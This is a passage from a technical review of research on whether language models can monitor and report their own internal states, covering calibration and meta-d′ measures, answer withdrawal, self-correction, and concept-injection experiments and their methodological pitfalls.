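Any minimum size for this task is no higher than 14 billion parameters, although these results look like an onset between 14 and 32 billion. When Atkinson and colleagues trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 14-billion-parameter model's 40 layers, its reports became much more accurate. They propose that a model has to store the weights early enough for its later layers to report them, which suggests that where training stores information can matter as much as the number of parameters.

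They then estimated how much each trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting, in 32 models that reported accurately and 32 that didn't. The patterns for the two tasks had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others, where 1 means identical. In the accurate models, contributions to both tasks peaked at layer 38 of 64. In the inaccurate ones, contributions to choosing peaked at layer 49, too late to influence the layers that contributed most to reporting.

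This is evidence that the accurate reports were grounded, as Lindsey's criteria require, and finding it did not require knowing whether the reports were true. However, the two groups overlap too much for the measure to classify a single model. The measure also doesn't establish privileged access, because an outsider could in principle work out the weights from the same choices.

One test is whether a model can detect its own quantization, which an outsider can barely detect. Developers often quantize models to save memory, storing each parameter in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, which makes it less precise. In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, named after a condition in which patients don't recognise their own impairments, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) tested whether four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could tell that they had been quantized.

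A classifier using the models' written answers identified the number of bits a little under 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Because the text contains so little evidence, the outsider's score should stay near chance at every model size, which makes matching much easier. A simple classifier using the activations was right nearly every time from the first quantized layer onwards. Yet none of the four models could reliably report its own state, even after seeing text it had written.

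Izawa and colleagues then trained a small add-on to help each model report its number of bits. Accuracy passed 90% within 600 training steps and eventually reached 100%. But when they quantized the models with a method not used in training, the add-on labelled 8-bit versions as 16-bit. It had learned to recognise the traces of one method and had not given the models a general ability to detect reduced precision in their parameters.

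## Testing whether a model can judge and correct its own answers

A model that can detect its own wrong answers can withhold or correct them, and testers can measure both. But larger models also get more answers right, which by itself raises many self-monitoring scores. These scores can therefore rise with model size even if larger models are no better at detecting their own errors.

### Separating accuracy from self-monitoring

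A common way to check a model's confidence is to measure its calibration. In a well-calibrated model, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) uses two imaginary models to explain why this measure can mislead. The first reports 90% confidence in every answer and gets 90% of them right. Its calibration error is zero, but its confidence gives no clue about which answers to check. The second gets 80% of its answers right, and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. A user who noticed this pattern could find every mistake, but the model's calibration error is 16 points, because its confidence is 5 points too low on four fifths of its answers and 60 points too high on the rest.

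Psychologists separate the type-1 task, which is answering the question, from the type-2 task, which is judging whether the answer is right. Type-2 sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If the model reports only that it is sure or unsure, then

type-2 sensitivity = z(*H*) − z(*F*),

where *H* is the share of its right answers that it was sure of and *F* is the share of its wrong answers that it was sure of. The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A model that is equally sure of its right and wrong answers scores 0, however sure it is.

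In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answers. The results imply that a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters claimed to know 58% of the answers it got right and 50% of those it got wrong, for a sensitivity of 0.20. The version with 7 billion parameters claimed to know 48% and 24%, for a sensitivity of 0.64. The larger model claimed to know the answer less often, but its claims better distinguished the answers it got right from those it got wrong.

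An accurate model can score well on a simpler measure, the share of its claims that match the results, by almost always answering yes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 91% on this measure, mostly because it got 93% of the questions right and its claim was yes for 96% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 82%, but its sensitivity was higher, at 0.95 compared with Gemini's 0.68.

When a model reports confidence on a finer scale, researchers often use the type-2 AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Random confidence gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike calibration error, AUROC would rank the more useful of Cacioli's two models higher. But AUROC and type-2 sensitivity both depend on how well the model answers the questions.

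### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

Signal detection theory offers a way to correct for this when each question has two possible answers. It treats the model as if every question gave it a single number, its evidence, which tends to be higher when the right answer is "yes". The model says yes if the evidence is above some cut-off, and it is sure if the evidence is far from the cut-off on either side. Its skill at the questions is

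d′ = z(share of "yes" questions it answers yes) − z(share of "no" questions it answers yes).

This is the distance between the average evidence on the two kinds of question, in standard deviations.

Here are three invented models that each answer 1,000 questions, half of which have the answer "yes". Their mistakes fall equally on both halves.

| | Small model | Large model | Wasteful large model |
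|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 691 | 841 | 841 |
| Right answers it was sure of | 309 (45%) | 500 (59%) | 376 (45%) |
| Wrong answers | 309 | 159 | 159 |
| Wrong answers it was sure of | 67 (22%) | 23 (14%) | 35 (22%) |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| d′ | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| meta-d′ | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| M-ratio | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The small and large models both use all of their evidence, and both report high confidence when it is more than one standard deviation from the cut-off. The large model still has a higher AUROC, because its answers are rarely wrong when its evidence is strong.

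Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer, which uses all its evidence when judging its confidence, would need to produce the same pattern of confidence as the model. The wasteful model answers as well as the large one, but its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only as well as the small model's. An ideal observer would need a d′ of only 1 to do that, so 1 is the wasteful model's meta-d′. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′, which is 0.5 for this model and 1 for the other two. The large model has a higher AUROC than the small one but the same M-ratio, so self-monitoring would seem to improve with size if a tester compared the two by AUROC, but not by M-ratio.

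In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) found this problem in real models. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral-Medium three tasks with two possible answers each, such as deciding whether a sentence was positive or negative, or whether it was missing a "the". Across models and tasks, the rank correlation between AUROC and d′ was 0.9. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC on one task than Mistral had on another, but a lower M-ratio. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the models' confidence reflected much, but not all, of the available evidence.

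The M-ratio has problems too. Servajean and Servajean cite recent doubts in psychology about whether it is fully independent of accuracy, and it assumes that the evidence follows bell curves. It also doesn't suit open-ended questions such as "Which city does this singer come from?", which have no pair of answers from which to calculate d′. In an early version of the trivia study, Cacioli dealt with this by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two answers. But d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of counts, which keeps their ratio near 1 regardless of how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

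Cacioli replaced it with a measure of how much knowing the model's confidence reduces the uncertainty about whether its answer is right. Confidence was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. For four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the reduction ranged from 15% to 30%. Keeping only the more confident half of the answers raised accuracy from 48% to 74% for the model with the most informative confidence, and from 63% to 80% for the one with the least informative.

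The early version also reported that the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence. This result was largely due to a marking error. The automatic marker missed many right answers that came inside longer sentences, including 53% of one model's. Once Cacioli fixed the marking, the rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness went from −1.00 to −0.80 on one set of questions and to zero on another. A right answer that is marked wrong looks like overconfidence, so if larger models write longer answers, the same error could make self-monitoring seem to get worse with size.

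### Letting a model withdraw its answer

Companies don't always reveal the probabilities their models assign. A tester can instead watch what a model does, much as researchers watched whether rats declined hard trials. In the tests that Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, gave to 20 models, a model could keep or withdraw each answer after giving it. The main score was the withdraw delta:

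withdraw delta = P(withdraw | wrong) − P(withdraw | right).

If a model withdraws 12 of 30 wrong answers (40%) and 7 of 70 right ones (10%), its delta is 30 points. A model that keeps every answer, or withdraws every answer, scores 0.

The battery had 524 questions on six tasks, from learning invented words to comparing the sizes of numbers. Five models kept nearly every answer. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers on five of the tasks, although it got every question right on four of them. Eight models had an average delta of at least 15 points. One task had 90 questions designed to test self-monitoring, and here Cacioli compared sizes within three families:

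| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 30.1 (80B) | 21.8 (235B) | 11.2 (480B) |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.1 (nano) | 22.4 (mini) | 27.7 (full) |
| Gemma | 18.3 (1B) | 18.3 (12B) | 16.7 (27B) |

Cacioli concludes that no single trend with size holds for every family, which may be true, but these figures are weak evidence for it. Each model was asked each question only once. If a model got 20 of the 90 wrong, chance could move the share of those wrong answers that it withdrew by about 20 percentage points either way, which is more than the whole rise for GPT-5.4. All three families could have the same trend, or no trend at all. Three sizes are also too few to test statistically for a break in the curve.

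The Qwen figures have another problem, because the largest model is designed for programming and the other two are general assistants. The fall disappears when the deltas are averaged over five tasks (29.5, 23.1 and 31.2 points). The rise for GPT-5.4 remains after averaging (5.1, 23.0 and 27.9 points), but OpenAI has not published the sizes of those models. Post-training made a larger difference than size. The ordinary 80-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 29.5 points, and the version trained to reason at length averaged 1.5.

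A withdraw delta also depends on how readily a model withdraws answers, whether right or wrong. A model that withdraws 50% of its wrong answers and 16% of its right ones has a delta of 34 points. If those shares drop to 16% and 2%, the delta falls to 14 points, but the type-2 sensitivity is still about 1. A falling delta may therefore mean only that the larger models in a family withdraw answers less readily. Testers can check by converting the two shares to z-scores before subtracting them.

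Cacioli also says that the models' rankings for accuracy and self-monitoring are largely inverted. But the correlation between accuracy and average delta was slightly positive, at 0.16, so the two seem mostly unrelated. Cacioli cites the trivia study as support, but relies on the early version with the marking error.

Even a large delta may come from clues in the question. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an online research report, describes a game in which a model can answer a question or hand it to a teammate whose record it has seen. A model's score is the correlation between choosing to answer a question and having answered it correctly earlier. No model scored above 0.32, and surface features such as question length may explain part of that correlation. After statistical controls for some of these features, larger and more recent models still tended to do better, though GPT-4.1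 did worse than the older GPT-4o.

### Whether self-monitoring improves with size

The expectation that self-knowledge improves smoothly with size dates to 2022, when Saurav Kadavath and colleagues showed in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that language models could predict better than chance whether their own answers were right. Liu and colleagues report in their survey that later studies have generally linked larger size to better metacognition, but that the evidence consists of few data points, mostly from models with fewer than 9 billion parameters or from commercial models of unknown size.

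The Qwen2.5 models that Park and colleagues tested fit the expectation until the team trained them. To train a model, the team made many copies of it, each with small random changes to its parameters, and shifted the model towards the copies that did best. A copy scored one point for a right answer and another for correctly saying whether it knew the answer. A copy that said it didn't know therefore scored one point whether its answer was right or wrong, so it had nothing to gain by failing on purpose.

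| Parameters | Sensitivity before training | Sensitivity after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| 3 billion | 0.29 | 1.02 |
| 7 billion | 0.64 | 0.94 |

After training, the smallest model judged its own knowledge about as well as the largest did. It still got only 42% of the questions right, against 61% for the largest, so its improvement did not come from knowing more. It still claimed to know 58% of the answers it got right, but the share it claimed to know of those it got wrong fell from 50% to 23%. The team also taught a model some invented facts and then trained its self-reports only on real trivia. The model became better at telling which invented facts it knew, so it is less likely that it had simply memorised which trivia questions were hard.

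Any floor for this ability is therefore no higher than 1.5 billion parameters, even though sensitivity rose with size before the training.

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) extends the comparison to much larger models, the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Wang concludes that self-knowledge does not improve steadily with size. The main measure, the MIRROR gap, is the difference between a model's accuracy when it bets points on its answers and its accuracy when it simply answers. The gaps were 19, 21 and 10 percentage points, respectively. But this measure does not reflect whether the model bet more on its right answers than on its wrong ones, so it does not measure self-monitoring in the sense used here. The paper is also inconsistent about the trend, because its analysis of size reports a flat line even though the gap roughly halves between the two larger models.

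In another, more relevant experiment, Wang had models predict how likely they were to succeed at each of 112 tasks that combined two subjects, such as arithmetic and logic. These predictions were further off than the same model's predictions for one subject alone, by 58 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 43 for the 70-billion one and 49 for the 405-billion one. The smallest model did worst, but the largest did no better than the middle one. Since this is a form of calibration error, accuracy may affect it too.

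Wang also found that information about a model's weak subjects did little to reduce its failures unless something outside the model acted on it. The 16 models tested attempted and got wrong about 60% of the tasks in their weak subjects, whether or not they had seen their own scores. That share fell to 14% when separate software decided which tasks to hand over. Some of that fall is automatic, because a task that a model hands over can't count as its failure.

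### Recovering from mistakes during pretraining

A model that can't identify which of its answers are wrong might still find a mistake by rechecking its reasoning. Essential AI found signs of this behavior during pre-training, well before the reinforcement learning that many researchers thought produced it (*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, 2025).

Researchers took correct solutions to problems in mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge, and altered most of them with the help of other models so that each led to a wrong answer. They gave a model the problem and the flawed solution, added the word "Wait," and checked whether it reached the right answer. They ran this test on 40 versions of OLMo 2, a family of open models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining. A 7-billion-parameter version trained on 198 billion tokens, which took about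 8 × 10²¹ operations, could recover from some of the errors.

Recovery improved with training compute on all six sets of problems, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.84 between success and the logarithm of compute. Recovery also improved with size across six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Essential AI hypothesizes that there may be a critical level of reflection beyond which post-training is likely to turn a model into a good reasoner, but the experiments didn't include post-training.

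It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from better reflection. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* counts every right answer as a success, including those where the model never mentions the error. A model could ignore the flawed solution and solve the problem from scratch, and it would do this more often as it got better at mathematics. A tester could separate reflection from mathematical skill by also recording which problems each version solves without being shown a solution.

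Essential AI separately counted how often the models pointed out a mistake. This also rose with compute on every set, but every solution in the test contained a mistake, so a model that always wrote "I think I got it wrong" would have scored 100%. Adding an equal number of correct solutions would let the tester measure the false-alarm rate and then calculate sensitivity with z as before.

When the team used the models' own wrong solutions instead of planted errors, the link with compute was much weaker, with correlations for reaching the right answer ranging from 0.09 to 0.69. The choice of problems could explain this, so the result doesn't establish that models can't recognize their own mistakes. To compare all the versions of a given size on the same problems, the team kept only those that every version had failed, which removed any problem that became solvable with more pretraining. For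 the 32-billion-parameter model, 50 of the 1,209 problems in one mathematics set remained, and they were presumably the hardest.

### When a second look does harm

Reflection can also make a model's work worse. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) had three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters solve problems step by step, and had other AI models grade each step as right, partly flawed or wrong. On average across the three models, 50% to 69% of the right answers rested on flawed reasoning. Asking a model to critique and correct its reasoning lowered the average grade by 0.14 standard deviations, and asking it to verify each step lowered it by 0.15. Both effects were small, but they went in the same direction in 78% of the combinations of model, task and prompt.

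Advani proposes a "capacity threshold" below which models produce text that looks like reflection without reflecting. Advani places models with 7 to 9 billion parameters below this threshold and suggests looking for it at 40 to 70 billion or more. Without results from models larger than 9 billion parameters, there is no evidence yet that the harm stops at some size.

The proposed mechanism is also doubtful. Advani reports that critique reduced calculation errors but added invented facts and leaps of logic. However, the figures are shares of all flawed steps. Calculation errors fell from 60% to 56% of those steps, so the share of other errors had to rise, even if the number of invented facts stayed the same.

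Other results suggest that training and the task matter at least as much as size. *Think²* (2026) tested a prompt that leads a model through planning, monitoring and evaluation. The prompt cut Llama-3-8B's accuracy on school mathematics from 81% to 70%, but raised it from 53% to 68% on a test of finding errors. Qwen-3-8B, which is the same size but was trained to reason, performed well with the prompt. *When Hindsight is Not 20/20* (2024) found that reflection helped both ChatGPT and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on questions about common misconceptions, but hurt both on questions that required combining facts from several documents.

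The same paper found that reflection helped more when the first answer was wrong and when the question was hard. This complicates measuring a threshold. Suppose two models, on review, each correct 20% of their wrong answers and spoil 10% of their right ones. One starts with 30 right answers out of 100, corrects 14 and spoils 3, and ends with 41. The other starts with 80, corrects 4 and spoils 8, and ends with 76. Reflection helps the weaker model and hurts the stronger one, though they are equally good at reviewing. With these rates, the effect changes sign when a model starts with two thirds of its answers right. A tester who plotted only the change in accuracy could mistake that crossing for a threshold in reflection. Plotting the correction and spoiling rates separately avoids this.

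### Whether correcting a text requires a self-model

A language model can check its own solution without a self-model, much as an editor can find the errors in a stranger's essay without knowing anything about the stranger or much about himself. The model has the solution in front of it as text, so it can check the arithmetic without any information about how it came to write the wrong number. Essential AI's planted errors came from outside the model being tested, so finding and correcting them doesn't require a self-model either.

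A self-model could still help. For example, a model with some record of usually getting long multiplication wrong could check those steps first. To find out whether models do this, a tester could collect flawed solutions from two equally capable models and have each model correct both sets without being told who wrote them. The calculation used earlier for Llama and GPT-4o would then show whether models have an advantage in correcting their own mistakes. The result could well be negative, because a model that misread a question may misread it the same way when it checks. The models could still have self-models in that case, but any benefit from them would be smaller than the harm from repeating the same errors.

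The test is much harder to pass without self-knowledge when the model can't see its earlier answer. In another game from *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, a model answers a multiple-choice question and later gets the same question in a new conversation. The researchers tell the model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing it, and ask for a different one. To reliably avoid repeating its answer, the model has to work out what it would have said. As a control, the researchers tell the model that its answer was lost and ask it to choose again, because a change in wording alone sometimes changes the answer.

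Several models changed their answers more often after being told they were wrong than in the control, and newer and larger models tended to do this more. Probabilities were available for four of the models. When these four changed an answer, they switched to their original second choice 44% to 73% of the time, so they weren't picking at random. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 also became less certain overall, which would happen if they had just made their choices noisier without predicting anything. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 became more certain, which doesn't fit that explanation. Because the game needs only multiple-choice answers, a tester could run it, along with the lost-answer control, on every size in an open family of models.

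## Testing whether a model notices a change planted in its activations

When a model predicts its own answers or finds its own mistakes, an outsider can use most of the same evidence. Concept injection avoids this problem. An experimenter adds a known pattern to the model's activations and asks whether the model notices anything. The prompt is the same with and without the pattern, so an outsider who reads only the prompt can only guess whether the pattern was added.

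### How to inject a concept

The experimenter first needs a vector, meaning a list of numbers, that represents a concept. Lindsey chose 50 random words and gave the model a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" for each one, recording the activations in one layer just before the reply. Subtracting the average for other words leaves what is particular to bread:

*v* = *h*(bread) − average of *h*(other words),

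where *h* stands for the recorded activations. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers in each such list. If there were only three, and they were (2, 1, 4) for bread and (1, 1, 2) on average for other words, the vector would be (1, 0, 2).

Next the experimenter chooses a layer and a strength, α, and runs the model on a new prompt. At the chosen layer, software replaces the activations *h* for each selected token with

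*h*′ = *h* + α*v*.

At a strength of α = 2, activations of (5, 3, 1) would become (7, 3, 5), and later layers would compute from the altered numbers. The change has no effect if α is too low, and the model writes nonsense if α is too high.

The model is told that a researcher can plant "thoughts" in it and will do so on half of the trials. It is then asked whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about. On the remaining trials the researcher adds nothing. Another AI model usually reads the replies and scores detection (whether the model reports a thought) separately from identification (whether it names the right concept). The net detection rate is the share of trials with a planted thought on which the model reports one, minus the share of untouched trials on which it does. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 both detected and named the concept on about 20% of trials with a planted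 thought. Lindsey saw no false alarms in 100 untouched trials with any of the released Claude models.

The main advantage of this method is that the experimenter knows the right answer and knows that it isn't in the text. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines an earlier test in which the state did come from the text. Researchers had sorted short descriptions of people's actions into two groups according to the activations they produced in Llama 3.1 8B, and the model could learn from examples to predict the group. A simple classifier that had only the input words, before any layer had processed them, did at least as well, so the model's success need not reflect knowledge of its own activations. When Singh and colleagues made the groups unrelated to the meaning of the descriptions, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always naming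 the larger group.

### Untouched trials and lucky settings

Without untouched trials, a model that always claims to detect something would score 100%. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that Google's Gemma 3 27B, before post-training, reported about 40% of injections but also reported one on 42% of untouched trials.

Showing that a model rarely gives false alarms takes many untouched trials. A model that falsely reports an injection in 10% of untouched trials still has a 4% chance of getting through 30 of them without a false alarm. Zero false alarms in 30 trials therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 10%, and zero in 100 that it is probably below 3%.

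Choosing the best layer and strength after seeing the scores can also overstate how often the model detects a change. Suppose a model says "yes" 5% of the time whatever the tester does. A tester who tries 15 layers and 5 strengths, with 50 trials for each combination, will probably find at least one combination where the model says "yes" at least 14% of the time. Singh and colleagues addressed this by rerunning their best settings on fresh trials.

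Strong injections also garble many replies, and some researchers leave these out of the detection rate. If 90 of 100 replies are nonsense and 5 of the other 10 report an injection, the detection rate is 50% among coherent replies but 5% across all trials. Publishing both figures is best, because the share of garbled replies may change with model size.

Strengths are also hard to compare because papers scale their vectors differently. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, multiplied each vector by α without rescaling it first. Hahami and colleagues first scaled every vector to a length of 1. The vector (1, 0, 2) has a length of about 2.2, so a strength of 2 adds a change of length 4.5 with the first method and 2 with the second. Even a change of the same length may be larger relative to one model's usual activations than to another's. Stating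 the strength as a fraction of the usual activation length would make comparisons between model sizes fairer.

### When injection changes every answer

An injection might make a model say "yes" to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues tested this in *Detecting the Disturbance* (2026). They injected vectors into Llama 3.1 8B and asked it either whether it had detected a thought or whether something absurd was true, such as that humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

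The model's lean towards "yes" is the natural logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". This equals the difference between the model's scores for the two words, called logits. A lean of 0 means the words are equally likely, and a negative lean favours "no". With no injection, the lean on the introspection question was −3.96, which makes "yes" about 2% likely if those are the only two options. A strong injection at the first layer raised the lean by 3.19, which made "yes" about 32% likely. After adjustment for the model's usual preference for "no", this looked like 97% detection accuracy.

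But the same injection raised the lean on the absurd questions by 3.22. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the correlation between the two shifts was 0.999, and the average difference between them was −0.006 logits, which is indistinguishable from zero. So the model's "yes" was no evidence that it had noticed anything. ("Yes-bias", the usual name for this problem, fits only the early layers. From layer 8 onwards, injections pushed both kinds of question slightly towards "no".)

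Lindsey had run a similar control on Claude Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions. The online study *Introspection or entropy?* objects that counting answers can hide a shift. Suppose an injection raises the lean by 4 on every question. If the lean starts at −12 on whether the Earth is flat, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.0006% to 0.03%, and a tester will almost never see that answer. If it starts at −2 on whether the model detects a thought, the probability rises from 12% to 88%. The control shows almost no change in answers even though the injection shifted the lean equally on both questions.

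The study made this comparison in logits for 14 open models from five families, injecting 50 concepts at seven depths and five strengths. On average, injection moved answers to the introspection question only 0.013 logits further towards "yes" than answers to the factual questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to +0.16. But this difference varied widely between models. It was +4.14 for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and +3.27 for a Llama model with 3 billion, but −2.79 for an OLMo model with 7 billion and −2.83 for a Qwen model with 32 billion. These four figures would be a poor basis for claiming that the difference rises or falls with model size.

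Reversing the questions helps to explain the shifts. In several models, injection pushed the answer to whether the Earth is round towards "no", which would not happen if it simply favoured "yes". Across all the questions, injection tended to weaken whatever preference the model started with, so firm answers moved further towards uncertainty than hesitant ones. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters was an exception, becoming more inclined to say that an injected trial was untouched.

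If shifts depend on the starting point, comparing logits isn't entirely fair either. The model may start with a much firmer "no" to "Is the Earth flat?" than to the introspection question, which leaves more room for a shift toward "yes". A model could then detect the planted change and still show no larger shift on the introspection question than on the control. A better control would be a question with the same starting difference between the "yes" and "no" logits as the introspection question.

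### Switching the vector off before asking

The 14-model study kept the vector active while the models answered. A member of another team replied that this adds noise to the answer and makes naming the concept too easy. Once a model has written "Yes, I detect an injected thought about", an active vector for oceans makes "oceans" a likely next word even if the model has recognised nothing.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) mainly tested a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and 64 layers. They injected a concept vector into layers 21 to 42 while the model processed the opening message and a fixed reply to it. The model stored its activations for those tokens, as transformers normally do. The team then removed the vector and asked whether the model detected an injected thought in the earlier turn. Because the earlier text was fixed, any effect of the injection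 on the answer had to come through the stored activations.

Injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9% when the prompt explained how a model might introspect, but only from 0.2% to 0.3% without that explanation. Replacing the concept vector with random noise of the same length had almost no effect.

The team also asked four kinds of control question. For questions with obvious answers, the answer probabilities moved by less than 0.2 percentage points, but this is weak reassurance because they started close to 0% or 100%, where even a large shift in logits barely changes the probability. Questions that confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, are a better control. Their probabilities moved by up to 25.8 points, and with some prompts they moved more than those for the introspection question. The increase in "yes" answers to the introspection question is therefore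 only moderate evidence that the model detects the planted change.

The evidence that the model can identify the injected concept is harder to explain as noise. The team injected one of nine concepts, then showed the model a numbered list of them in shuffled order and asked for the number of the injected one. If all nine are equally likely, there are log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits of uncertainty about which was injected. The model's choices removed up to 1.66 bits, leaving at least 1.51, which is about the uncertainty among three equally likely concepts. Results varied greatly by concept. The model picked "programming" nearly every time the team had injected it, but never correctly picked "cats" or "bread".

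The 1.66 bits is only the best result from 24 prompts. The standard wording gave 0.61 bits without the explanation and 1.05 bits with it. The team also took the model's choices from layer 62, by applying the final output step to that layer's activations, and the signal weakened between there and the actual output.

Lederman and Mahowald point out that an effect can persist without the model recognising it. Someone who has spent the morning hearing about programming might pick "programming" from a list without knowing why. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit and note that the prompt under which the model identified concepts best was one where it detected them no better than chance. Their result shows that specific information about an earlier state can influence a later choice, but not that the model knows it has been in that state.

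### Questions that a bias towards "yes" can't answer

Another solution is to ask a question that can't be answered "yes". In *Introspection via localization*, Godet (2025) showed models five short sentences, injected a concept into the tokens of one, and asked which sentence it was. Godet wrote the start of the reply, up to the word "SENTENCE", so the model only had to supply a number.

Each trial asks the question five times, with the injection in a different sentence each time. A model that always answers "3" is therefore right one time in five, the same as guessing. A general bias towards "yes" doesn't affect the score, and general confusion only lowers it. Gemma 3 27B was right 98% of the time at its best layer, although that figure is based on 50 answers.

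*Detecting the Disturbance* used ten sentences with Llama 3.1 8B, whose "yes" answers had turned out to be uninformative. At the best setting, Llama identified the sentence with the injected concept 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The researchers also injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked which was stronger. They then swapped the strengths and asked again, so a model that always picked the first sentence would be right half the time. Llama was right 83% of the time when the strengths were 3 and 7.

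Both abilities depended heavily on the layer. Llama located sentences well only when the injection came in the first few of its 32 layers, and from layer 11 it did no better than chance. In Hahami and colleagues' fine-tuning study, the same model, before any extra training, located sentences with 16.8% accuracy on average across layers and strengths, but with 100% accuracy at the best combination. A tester could therefore report that an 8-billion-parameter model can barely detect injections or that it can locate them almost perfectly, depending on the question and on whether the score is a peak or an average. The fine-tuning study used peak scores when it reported an onset at 2 to 3 billion parameters.

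Accuracy plausibly depends on the injection layer because a late injection leaves too few layers to turn the signal into an answer. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that fetch information from earlier tokens. When Hahami and colleagues injected a concept at layer 2, all 32 heads in layer 3 increased their attention most to the altered sentence. The right answer took many more layers to form, and the disturbance faded in the meantime. In a version with five sentences, they applied the output step to successive layers and found 28% accuracy at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20.

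### Noticing a state or noticing an odd sentence

Every judgment a model makes about its input depends on its activations, whether it is finding the altered sentence or the only sentence about a dog. After an injection in an early layer, the later layers receive roughly what a slightly different sentence would have produced. The model may therefore be noticing an oddity in the text, as a proofreader notices a smudged word, without any self-knowledge. Llama succeeded only with early injections, which fits this explanation well. Hahami and colleagues attribute the result to general-purpose mechanisms, the same ones that process ordinary meaning.

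A reader of Godet's post ran a control on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. When asked about abstractness instead of an injected thought, the model picked the altered sentence at least as often. The vectors came from pairs such as "dog" and "animal", so they may have made a sentence seem more abstract. When Godet asked which sentence a model preferred, it picked the altered one no more often than chance, so the injection doesn't make a model choose that sentence whatever the question. Godet takes both results as support for introspection, since an injected thought might well seem abstract to the model. But a model can judge how abstract a sentence is without any information about itself.

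Singh and colleagues designed a more direct test. They injected a concept on some trials, and on others only told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B could tell injected trials from untouched ones, with few false alarms. But they also often reported an injected thought when only the prompt had changed. Their only options in this version were "injection" and "nothing", so "injection" may have been the more reasonable answer. When Singh and colleagues added the option of a manipulated prompt, Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, Qwen mostly chose "nothing", and Gemma 3 27B also failed.

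This suggests that the models' reports track whether something is unusual, not whether someone has altered their activations. The models may still have access to their own states. A passenger can know that he is dizzy without knowing whether the cause is his ears or the boat. Singh and colleagues agree that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from.

Some evidence also suggests that models can keep planted thoughts and text apart. Lindsey injected a representation of a word over the tokens of an unrelated sentence. All the Claude models tested could both repeat the sentence and name the word more often than chance, so an injection doesn't simply overwrite what the model reads.

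### Detecting something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. In general, the wrong guesses were common, pleasant words for concrete things, whatever the researchers had injected.

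Other experiments in the paper separate detecting an injection from naming the injected concept. In the usual prompt, the model's first reply is "Ok." When the researchers replaced this with the concept itself, such as "Bread.", Qwen's rate of correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points, but its detection rate rose by at most 11.4 points. Qwen still raised no false alarms on trials without an injection, so an odd word in its own reply wasn't enough to make it claim one.

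When the researchers stopped injecting at the end of the question, Qwen's detection rate hardly changed, but it mentioned the right concept much less often after injections in the middle and later layers. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct names appeared 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer. The simplest explanation is that the model detects a disturbance early and then guesses, and that the active vector sometimes pushes its own concept into the reply before the model answers "apple".

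The same explanation fits another result from the 14-model study. The prompt named a concept, such as oceans, and asked whether the model detected a thought about it. No model favoured "yes" significantly more when the injected concept matched the one in the question than when it was a remote one, such as masquerades. *Introspection or entropy?* treats this as evidence against introspection, but a model that detects a disturbance without identifying its content would produce the same result.

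Some changes are easier to detect than others, though. Lindsey had to use much larger random vectors before Opus 4.1 detected any, and even then the model reported only 9 in 100. In Gemma 3 27B, Macar and colleagues found detection rates of 97% for "trees" and 0% for "monuments".

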